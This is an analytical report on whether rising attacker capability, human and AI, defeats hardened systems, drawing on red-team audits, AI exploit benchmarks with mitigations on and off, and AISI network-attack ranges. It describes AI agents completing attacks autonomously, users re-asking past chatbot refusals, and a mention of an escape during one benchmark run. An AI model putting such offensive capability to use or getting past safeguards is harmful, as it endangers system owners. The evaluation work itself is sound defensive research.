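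Parker and colleagues describe the statically typed programs as 11 times less likely to have a security flaw, but the figure is a ratio of odds. If 30% of those programs had a flaw, 11 times the odds would mean that about 83% of the C and C++ programs had one, which is less than three times the share. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 2 to 50 times the odds.

A third of the C and C++ programs had a flaw that let an attacker crash them by misusing memory, but none of the programs in other languages did. The safer languages blocked that kind of attack but not others. Attackers could tamper with data in 45% of the programs in dynamically typed languages such as Python, about the same as the 43% for C and C++.

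Most of the successful programs relied on experts' existing work. One team sent all the traffic between its bank and cash machine through a standard encryption library, so its rivals would have had to break the library. The best databases checked permissions in one place instead of repeating the check for every command. Weak programs often had no encryption or used it wrongly. Researchers who later examined 866 exploits from the contests traced them to 182 separate vulnerabilities. They argue in the magazine ;login: (2020) that prevention should focus more on conceptual difficulties than on careless mistakes.

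The contests measured attackers' skill only through rough proxies. Teams found about one more security flaw for each extra member, and teams that had built a working program of their own found about four more than teams that had not. Years of programming experience, security courses and the use of advanced analysis tools did not significantly predict how many flaws a team found. The first two results modestly support the claim that success rises with capability, since more people and a better understanding of the target are both forms of capability. But the statistical model explained only a fifth of the variation between teams, and the contests were not a controlled experiment, so teams that built a working program may simply have been better programmers.

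In the final phase, builders could repair their programs to win back points. Their repairs covered 23% of the valid flaw reports in the first contest, 38% in the second and 45% in the third, even though the organisers changed the prizes before the third contest to encourage more repairs. Builders with no customers have less reason to fix flaws, but the result is still a reason not to assume that defenders will fix every flaw they are shown.

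### People with AI help

In 2025 and 2026, researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, tested the rising-success claim more directly by keeping the targets fixed and varying the attackers' resources. AISI commissioned the first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) recruited 157 people, sorted them into tiers by skill and gave half of them AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three attack chains, each a sequence of steps making up a whole attack.

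The chatbots made little measurable difference. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with a technical background. These differences could easily be due to chance. Even comparing all the participants, in two groups of 78, gives a margin of error of up to 16 points, and the novices were only part of that sample. AI helped novices most with the first few questions, so it may have helped them more with getting started than with carrying out the attack.

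Safeguards also limited the chatbots. Half of the people with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. An attacker using a model with safeguards off might have gained more.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, also gave the same challenges to an AI agent working in place of the person and the chatbot. The agent was Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models carry out tasks on a computer. Running models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the human participants had had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left behind on the target, as an attacker with a foothold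 might.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install the program can now carry out attacks that neither novices nor technical users could carry out with the chatbots of 2025. This is plausible, but they inferred it without running a new trial with novices. The researchers operating the agent already knew the challenges, and a novice might not notice when the agent had gone wrong.

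Other evidence suggests that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong attackers without closing it. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour hacking contest in which about 73% of 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. The advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams and shrank steadily among higher-ranked ones. Teams chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference may reflect who entered. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that in another contest, many participants who had meant to work alongside an AI assistant handed it whole tasks under time pressure. Whether that helped depended strongly on their own expertise. Experts gave the assistant more technical detail and got better results.

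The RAND studies together are clear evidence of rising success, because the targets stayed the same while the success rate went from almost zero on the harder chains to 100%. But these were capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants hunt for a hidden piece of text and the designer builds in a way to find it. An attacker who solves all of them could still fail against a system whose builders tried to leave no way in. Nobody was defending the targets either, and Sperisen and colleagues call for future tests to include active defenders.

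### Tests on weapons and working organisations

Red teams that test real systems avoid this problem, because nobody has planted a solution. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the results of such tests on American weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Its report, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), describes serious vulnerabilities in nearly all of the weapons tested. In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

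The testers mostly used basic tools. Several systems ran commercial or free software with unchanged default passwords, which the testers looked up on the internet. Testers also exploited flaws that earlier tests had revealed. In one case, the programme had corrected only one of 20 known vulnerabilities, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again.

Detection was no better. One team worked for several weeks without being noticed, and another went unnoticed despite being deliberately noisy. One system's intrusion alarm correctly identified the attackers, but it was always red, so the operators ignored it. When a team rebooted another system to simulate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

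A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time taken to crack a password or enter a system is not a useful measure of security, because a determined enemy could spend months or years trying. The tests usually lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, so testers looked for the easiest way in and generally imitated attackers of low to moderate ability. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably did not know the full extent of the problem.

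More recent results are hard to find in public. The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), put its cyber findings on the F-22 fighter in a classified report and plans to do the same for a new jamming aircraft, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). When Air Force testers evaluated a military planning system, they collected only survey answers, which didn't give DOT&E enough data to judge how well the system would withstand a cyber attack. The Air Force still approved it for full deployment. DOT&E also lacked the data to make this judgment about the systems US Cyber Command uses for its own operations.

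According to earlier DOT&E reports, fairly simple radio attacks caused critical disruptions to missions in the 2023 fiscal year, and the office wanted more red teams to imitate advanced attackers. Five years earlier, red teams had been finding the Pentagon's networks harder to breach. But *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) reported that DOT&E estimated defences were not improving faster than the abilities of potential enemies. This official estimate bears on the parity claim, but it is not a measurement.

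The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also publishes accounts of its red-team work, which include some of the best examples of a control that held. A February 2023 advisory describes an assessment of a large infrastructure organisation whose security CISA considered mature. The team got in by sending deceptive emails to employees and then moved between several of the organisation's sites. It failed to reach one sensitive business system because the log-in required a second proof of identity. It had a workable plan for reaching another but ran out of time. The organisation never detected the team, even when the team tried to provoke a response.

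In a second case, which CISA published in November 2024, an employee opened the team's malicious files, but a technical control the team had not known about stopped the files from working. The team instead got in through a back door that an outside party had left after an earlier security assessment.

### What a red team's success rate can show

Red teams usually win, but GAO's cases are weak evidence that skilled attackers beat good defences. Many of the weapons had no high-level cybersecurity requirements when their development began, and until about 2014 the Pentagon paid little attention to cybersecurity when buying weapons. Some programmes already had lists of flaws that they had not fixed. These facts were on record before the attacks, so the judgement that the systems were poorly engineered doesn't depend on the red teams' success.

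A high success rate can also hide how much the attacker's skill matters. Suppose an average red team and an excellent one each test the same 100 systems. Eighty have an easy way in that any competent team would find, and the other 20 are well engineered. The average team gets into one of those 20 and the excellent team gets into 10, so their overall success rates are 81% and 90%. The excellent team is ten times as successful against the well-engineered systems, but the overall rates differ by only nine percentage points. If each team tested only 20 systems, chance could easily reverse their order.

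GAO's testers were short of time and deliberately took the easiest route. A team that can get in through a weak control has no reason to try a strong one, so their reports contain little evidence about whether well-engineered controls would have held. The testers' use of simple methods should therefore neither reassure nor alarm defenders about those controls.

CISA's 2023 case is harder to dismiss, because its own team judged the organisation's security to be mature and still moved through the network unnoticed. But the team did not get past the second log-in check in the time it had, so whether the attackers won depends on whether the target is the organisation or that control. In the 2024 case, too, one control held and the team went around it.

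A red team's overall result mostly tests whether an organisation has left any route open, and a large organisation has many, rather than whether capability defeats well-engineered controls. Testing the controls themselves would require a record of which ones the team tried to get past, how long it spent on each and whether it succeeded, preferably for teams of different ability. The public reports contain only fragments of this information. GAO mentions one weapon system that satisfactorily kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people who could get physically close to it. A sounder test is to aim a red team at one carefully built component, as the Pentagon's research agency did with formally verified drone software.

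Cases in which an active defender stopped the team are even rarer. In one of GAO's tests, the operators noticed the intruders and tried to block them, but the team easily got around their countermeasures. The Tularosa decoys gave a reliable early signal, but nobody was there to act on it. Even a correct signal may not be enough, since the weapon operators ignored an alarm that was always red. The human studies don't establish how much a competent defender could do with a warning 12 minutes into an attack, though researchers have begun to test AI attackers against AI defenders.

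## AI exploit tests with defences switched on and off

Researchers can give an AI model the same flaw twice, once with mitigations off and once with them on, because the model can start the second attempt with no memory of the first. They can then repeat the comparison with a stronger model. Experiments with human attackers can rarely repeat an attack with only one defence changed, because people remember what they learned the first time.

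### How the tests keep score

Many of these tests use capture-the-flag scoring, as the RAND challenges did. The attacker must submit a hidden text, called the flag, which is stored where the attacker has no permission to read it. Anyone who submits the flag must therefore have broken the security rules, and a program can check the submission automatically. An attacker who completes most of an exploit but doesn't get the flag scores zero.

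For *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) collected 898 real vulnerabilities that software makers had since patched. 520 were in ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 were in V8 (the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and related browsers), and 193 were in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. For many of the vulnerabilities, nobody had shown that a working exploit was possible.

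For each task, the model received the source code of the vulnerable version, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. It had two hours to turn the flaw into an exploit that ran code without authorisation and fetched the flag. The test therefore measures exploitation after an attacker has found a flaw, when mitigations are the main remaining obstacle.

AI judges then read the record of each winning attempt to check that the model had used the given flaw and not another one. In a sample of 58 attempts, one judge agreed with human experts every time and the other agreed 56 times. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the given flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210, with 120 through the given flaw. A real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the lower figures understate the danger to these programs. But the programs were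 old versions, and the models may already have known about some of their other flaws.

All of these runs had safeguards off. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's usual filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88% of attempts before the model used any tools, and the rest did not get past preliminary exploration.

### The same flaws with mitigations on

The main results came from runs with the mitigations off. Wang and colleagues re-ran each model's solved tasks with standard mitigations on. One mitigation, used in all three kinds of software, made it hard to predict where code and data would sit in memory. Ordinary programs also had a check for signs of memory tampering, the browser engine had a sandbox meant to confine any damage to its own part of memory, and Linux limited how much of the kernel an ordinary program could reach.

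| Model | Successes with mitigations off | Successes with mitigations on | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The mitigations stopped most of each model's exploits, but a smaller share for more capable models. They also widened the gaps between models, because easy targets make differences in skill harder to see, as they do with human red teams. Mythos Preview solved about three times as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with mitigations off, and 15 times as many with them on.

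The four zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because those models had few successful exploits to begin with. Even if each of Opus 4.6's 15 exploits had GPT-5.5's 17.5% chance of surviving, there would be a 6% chance that none did. The four weaker models had 38 successes between them. At GPT-5.4's survival rate, there would be about an 11% chance that none of the 38 survived, so these results can't show that the four models were any worse than GPT-5.4 at getting past mitigations.

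The ranking also depends on the kind of software.

| Target | Mythos Preview, off → on | GPT-5.5, off → on | GPT-5.4, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 → 25 | 71 → 10 | 38 → 2 |
| Browser engine | 38 → 17 | 27 → 3 | 15 → 0 |
| Linux kernel | 12 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 1 → 1 |

Ranking attackers from less to more capable is only an approximation. Mythos Preview was well ahead on the browser engine, but GPT-5.5 was ahead on the Linux kernel with mitigations on or off. Wang and colleagues consider kernel exploits an especially important sign of advanced ability, because other programs running at the same time make the kernel's memory hard to predict and a crash gives the attacker little information. The two models also solved different tasks, so an attacker who ran both would have solved 186 with mitigations off, 29 more than with Mythos Preview alone.

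A newer model is not always a stronger attacker. Opus 4.7 came out after Opus 4.6 but solved fewer than half as many tasks. Its records show that it often stopped early after concluding that a flaw could not be exploited.

### What the re-runs leave open

Re-running only the solved tasks probably exaggerates the effect of the mitigations. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task in 60% of attempts. If it solves 100 such tasks and then repeats them under the same conditions, it will fail about 40. Some of the fall from 157 to 45 could therefore be due to chance. The weaker models may also succeed less consistently, in which case chance would explain part of the difference in survival rates too. Repeating the solved tasks with the mitigations still off would show how many failures occur without them.

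Other features of the design lower the count. Each model had one attempt per task, and it was not tested with mitigations on for tasks it had failed with them off. The two-hour limit was also too short for the strongest model, Mythos Preview. In runs of up to six hours with mitigations off, it was still producing new exploits well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, at roughly 15 exploits.

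The comparison between models is also imperfect. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, and each survival rate comes from a different set of tasks because each model re-ran only the tasks it had solved.

The number of solvable tasks is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the benchmark creators' estimate that 60% to 70% of the flaws permit a working exploit with mitigations off. The share is presumably lower with mitigations on, but nobody has published an estimate. This matters for the no-limit claim because a failed run looks the same whether a mitigation made the exploit impossible or only too slow for a two-hour test. A stronger model might succeed in the second case but not the first.

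### Flaws that experts expected to be exploitable

ExploitBench avoids some of this uncertainty. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 patched flaws in V8 that experts knew or strongly suspected could give an attacker control of the engine. Epoch AI notes that it tests ordinary release versions with their mitigations on. It scores models on a ladder of 16 abilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes inside the engine, so they get credit for partial progress rather than only for capturing a single flag.

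*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached the top of the ladder, control of one browser tab, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the benchmark's standard software, though one did on two flaws with its own proprietary software. To take over the computer, an attacker would still have to escape the browser's outer sandbox.

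Mythos Preview succeeded on 51% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench with mitigations on, but on only 17 of the 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. The difference comes from the design of the tests. ExploitBench used flaws that looked promising, gave the model the patch as a clue and counted the best of six attempts. ExploitGym included many flaws that may not be exploitable, withheld the patch and re-ran only the 38 tasks that the model had already solved. ExploitBench is closer to the situation of a patient attacker who picks a good flaw, while ExploitGym is closer to that of an attacker who has to use whatever flaw is available. Neither figure can be treated as a general success rate for AI attackers against a browser engine's mitigations.

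Epoch AI combined these results with those of about a dozen other benchmarks into an index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend in AI hacking ability, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The index shows that AI hacking ability improved faster than expected, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over to defended systems, because it mixes tests that had mitigations on with tests that had them off.

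Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a file-transfer library that people and AI tools had already examined very thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This is slight evidence that a stronger attacker finds less in code that has already been carefully checked.

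### GPT-6 Astra and hardened targets

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores on several exploit tests, all with safeguards off.

| Test | Mitigations | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | On | 78.5% | 100% |
| 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 | Apparently on, since the test used official Chrome releases | 5.5%, or 11.5% with fewer limits | 39.0% |
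| ExploitGym | Not stated; off in the original test | 30.3% | 42.4% |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is less impressive than it sounds. A model gets full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts gives it control of the engine, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

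OpenAI built the test on recent flaws to avoid memorisation, since all of them became public after Astra's training data ended. The lower score of 39% does not show how much of the 100% came from memory, because the tests also differ in other ways. Some of the newer flaws may not permit a full exploit, which would lower the score, while Astra found and used two zero-days of its own during the test, which may have raised it. The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence than either score. Even with the more generous figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra did more than three times as well on flaws that neither model could have memorised.

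OpenAI did not state whether the mitigations were on for Astra's ExploitGym run, which makes the score less useful here. If they were off, and if 60% to 70% of the flaws permit an exploit, Astra solved between 61% and 71% of the solvable tasks. Astra's score is not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 157 out of 898, because OpenAI used a slightly smaller version of the test and removed the time limit. That version also keeps the test environment offline, which reduces the risk of an escape like the one during an earlier ExploitGym run. Without matched Astra runs with the mitigations on and off, it is unclear whether the survival rate has kept rising beyond 29%.

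OpenAI also had its own experts supervise attempts on real products. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, web access, ordinary research tools and up to 64 copies of itself, but didn't suggest where to look. Astra found several zero-days in the browser and after 29 hours had an exploit that broke out of the sandbox. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual mitigations. They told Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's access to full control of the operating system, which had a hardened configuration, in no more than 12 hours.

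The browser test was an accidental comparison of defences switched on and off. The missing mitigations delayed Astra by 12 hours but did not stop it. This is only one case, though, and Astra already had a working exploit to adapt. OpenAI withheld the products' names because some copies may still be vulnerable, so outsiders cannot judge how well the targets were defended. The operating-system attack also assumed the attacker already had a foothold on the machine.

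These tests helped OpenAI decide how to classify Astra. A model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra was its first model to do so. The two expert tests alone cannot establish that Astra can exploit "many" systems, as the first criterion requires, and much of the other evidence comes from benchmarks.

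Some of the outside evidence comes from Irregular, whose FrontierCyber challenges use current products with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges and Astra solved 86. Astra's success rates were 63% on Easy, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

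Failing all seven Elite challenges does not prove that the Elite tier is far harder than the Hard tier, because a model with a 35% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about one time in 20. The tier labels are also only a rough guide to difficulty, since Irregular grouped the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy.

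OpenAI's claim that Astra broke hardened products and Irregular's finding that it broke no fully hardened target can both be true. The two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened", and they chose different targets. In one of Irregular's successful browser attacks, for example, the testers had switched off the sandbox that would normally contain the damage. OpenAI's set-up, with up to 64 copies working for as long as 41 hours, may also have made Astra a stronger attacker than in Irregular's tests. A success against one hardened product shows that such targets can be broken with some combination of model, software and time, but not how often that combination would succeed.

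### Mitigations that rely on friction

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic published results that suggest why they expected friction to lose much of its value. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment.

Some of the later evidence fits the prediction well. On one ExploitBench flaw, Mythos Preview produced an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known ones were unreliable. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as having discussed the model's plan with another expert, who had written an earlier exploit for that flaw. The two dismissed the plan as too complex, but its complexity did not protect the software against a model that could work through it.

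Withholding a program's source code is another kind of friction. It slows attackers down, but they can still work out what the program does by studying the compiled version. OpenAI tested models on this task using 262 compiled programs whose source code had never been public. Astra fully worked out 88% of them in a single attempt, compared with 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Mitigations also raise the cost of each working exploit. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per ExploitGym task, including the tasks it failed, or about $260 per working exploit with mitigations off. If the same spending is divided among only the exploits that survived the mitigations, the figure rises to about $1,500. For GPT-5.4, the weaker model, it rises from about $420 to $7,600. Leaving out the cost of the re-runs, the mitigations multiplied the cost per exploit by about 18 for GPT-5.4 and by less than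 six for GPT-5.5.

However, more time helped only Mythos Preview, which had the skill to use it. Opus 4.6 is just as tireless, but it made almost no progress after the first half hour of a six-hour run. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes friction-based protections as crumbling against a tireless machine. That seems too strong as a description of standard mitigations in general, since those in ExploitGym still stopped 71% of the best model's exploits.

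Carlini and colleagues also predicted that hard barriers will keep their value, which is harder to check against these results. ExploitGym's re-runs switched on several mitigations at once, so the totals don't show which one stopped an exploit. The closest thing to a hard barrier in the test is probably the wall inside the browser engine, which is meant to remove a route from damaged data to the rest of memory. With the mitigations on, 45% of Mythos Preview's exploits survived there, compared with 23% in ordinary programs, whereas the survival rate should have been lower in the browser engine if hard barriers hold up best.

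One likely reason is that some of the browser flaws were in the barrier itself, so it gave little protection against an attacker exploiting them. Only 11% of GPT-5.5's exploits still worked against the same barrier, a slightly smaller share than in ordinary programs, so the result may also reflect a particular strength of Mythos Preview.

### The software around the model

Exploit tests can easily credit an AI model with work that the software around it did. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the contributions of the model and the software separately. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate flaws, then searched it for them using a small language model that ran on a laptop. The model had 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They added conventional security tools: a search for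 suspicious code patterns, a set of hand-written test inputs and a memory-error detector.

The full system found all nine flaws in about four minutes. When Riegler and colleagues removed the hand-made parts, the model could not trigger any of them. It pointed to the right line of code for two flaws but correctly identified the type of flaw for only one. In the full system, the pattern search and the hand-written inputs accounted for seven of the nine finds, and the one find credited to the model's own reading of the code duplicated another component's work.

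Riegler and colleagues improved their tools over five versions against the same nine flaws, so nine out of nine is not a realistic success rate. The gap between the two set-ups is more useful, but it comes from one small program and one weak model, and a stronger model might need much less help. Supporting software makes a difference to strong models as well. Riegler and colleagues cite a project called AgentFlow, which reported that pass rates on 89 general computing tasks ranged from 20% to 80% with the same model, depending on the software around it. AgentFlow also found ten zero-days in a widely used browser, using an openly available model and an automated search for better supporting software. That search took a week on a cluster of 192 specialised processors, so the attacker's capability also depended on computing budget.

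A model's failure in a test is evidence only about that set-up. Someone with better tools, more money or knowledge of a particular target may get further with the same model. Limits on a test's length can also affect the result. The recent-flaws test stopped models after 300 turns, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 5.5% to 11.5% when OpenAI ran the model at similar settings with fewer limits.

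## AI attacks on simulated company networks

A working exploit usually gives an attacker control of one program or one machine. To take over a company's network, the attacker must also find out what is connected to it, collect log-in details, move from machine to machine and recover when a step fails. Cyber ranges test whether an AI model can do all of this by itself. AISI has published results from three of them, and by December 2026 models had beaten all three.

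| Range | What it simulates | Planted way in | First to complete it (date of report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Yes | A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network | No | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) |

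### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack that starts with exploring the network and ends with controlling all of it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It measures their computing budgets in tokens, the fragments of words and code that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8.

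A bigger budget also helped. Raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%. The relationship was roughly log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in budget added about the same number of steps. The average number of steps after T million tokens is then

S(T) = S(10) + k × log₁₀(T / 10)

where k is the gain from each tenfold increase. For Opus 4.6, k was about 6, since its average rose from 9.8 steps to about 16. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens. If the line for Opus 4.6 continued, that model would need about a billion tokens to do as well, so the better model was worth roughly a tenfold increase in budget.

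Attackers can easily increase their capability by buying more tokens, which takes no technical skill. But extra budget seems to help strong models most. The Decoder describes a later AISI chart in which older models such as GPT-4o level off early while the newest improve steeply. In ExploitGym, extra hours likewise helped Mythos Preview but not Opus 4.6. The performance of Opus 4.6 might therefore have leveled off well before a billion tokens.

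Counting steps also exaggerates progress, because some steps take much longer than others. The best run by any of the seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so by that measure the model had done 43% of the work. These estimates are rough. By April, AISI had raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

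Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 later completed it in 2 of 10, according to gentic.news, or 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Either way, ten attempts are too few to tell the two models apart. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. That doubling is weak evidence by itself, because if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The steady rise across seven models is more convincing.

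Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, was harder for the models. The most recent of the seven models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step. Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack in April. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. About a month later, the newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The April failure was therefore a poor guide to how well the industrial part could resist an attack and to how long it would be before a model completed the range.

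### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to test whether a model can break into a network that people have seriously tried to secure, something neither of these ranges could show. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose builders modelled the likely threats, put the design through a security review and did not deliberately leave a way in.

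The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Zorz reports that the company separates its accounts and machines into three groups, for ordinary business, systems management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection (software that looks for attacks on individual machines and blocks them) runs automatically. The models started on a machine connected to the company's network, with no account on that network. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research group and gave them no other guidance.

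| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed Mythos Preview on the much easier Last Ones. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares building a test with passing it, not AI with human attackers.

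Both Astra models did original research during the attack. They formed hypotheses about how the network's services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Original research matters because an attacker that can only reuse published methods should run out of them on a well-maintained network, as the students at Chalmers did when they reached the innovative phase.

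A model could succeed in all 12 runs even if its true success rate were below 100%. With a true rate of 78%, it would do so about one time in 20. All the runs used the same network, so they don't show how much success would vary across hardened networks.

The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is strong evidence for the claim that success rates are rising, although AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The difference nearly disappears on an easier test, Irregular's short network-attack challenges, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

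### The limits of the Zero Energy test

AISI listed many limits, and they do not all point the same way. Most of them helped the attacker:

- The automated protection could block some actions, but no person or AI investigated alerts or threw the intruder out.
- The mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, without first breaking into the machines that face outwards. They still had no log-in details, but AISI treats this as equivalent to starting with a foothold.
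- AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which isolates stored log-in secrets from the rest of the machine. They did not work well with the software that simulated the network.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

The missing updates are perhaps the least artificial of these, since many real companies are at least two months behind. Credential Guard may matter more, because it is closer to a hard barrier than to friction and protects the log-in secrets an attacker needs to move through a network. The test cannot show whether it would have stopped the models or only delayed them.

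Other features of the range may have made the attack harder. The models had no internet access. The network had no real users, so the models could not trick anyone into opening a file, as CISA's red team did to get into a large infrastructure organisation. It had no cloud services or forgotten old machines. A small, tidy network gives an attacker less to search but also fewer ways in.

AISI tested the models with safeguards off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released that model with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested. Safeguards affect who can use the model's abilities but have little bearing on whether those abilities can defeat a hardened network.

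AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a larger budget or a human helper could improve a model's performance, and a simulated network that a model always beats can't measure further improvement. These are good reasons to treat the findings as a minimum for what the models can do, but not for how often they would succeed against a real company, because an active defender could lower that rate.

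### Whether hardening holds

Zero Energy is evidence against the claim that careful hardening alone can keep out the most capable attackers. Experts reviewed its design before any model attacked it.

The router mistake complicates this conclusion because the network the models attacked differed slightly from the one the reviewers had approved, and the outer defences went largely untested. But builders of layered networks expect attackers to get past the outer defences eventually, and they rely on the inner layers to contain them. Those inner layers failed in every completed run by the two Astra models.

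A specialist team spent five months on a small network with no customers, no staff and no old equipment, and still left an unintended opening. Companies that run larger networks and change them every week probably make more such mistakes. Even a well-designed defence offers little practical protection if it holds only when its builders make no mistakes. AISI plans to run the next version both from outside the network and from a foothold inside it, which should show how much the outer defences add.

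The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as exposing less to the internet and installing security updates within hours. There are good reasons to do both, but Zero Energy is weak evidence for exposing less to the internet, because the models never had to get past the internet-facing machines. The result is better evidence for monitoring activity inside the network.

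### When another AI defends the network

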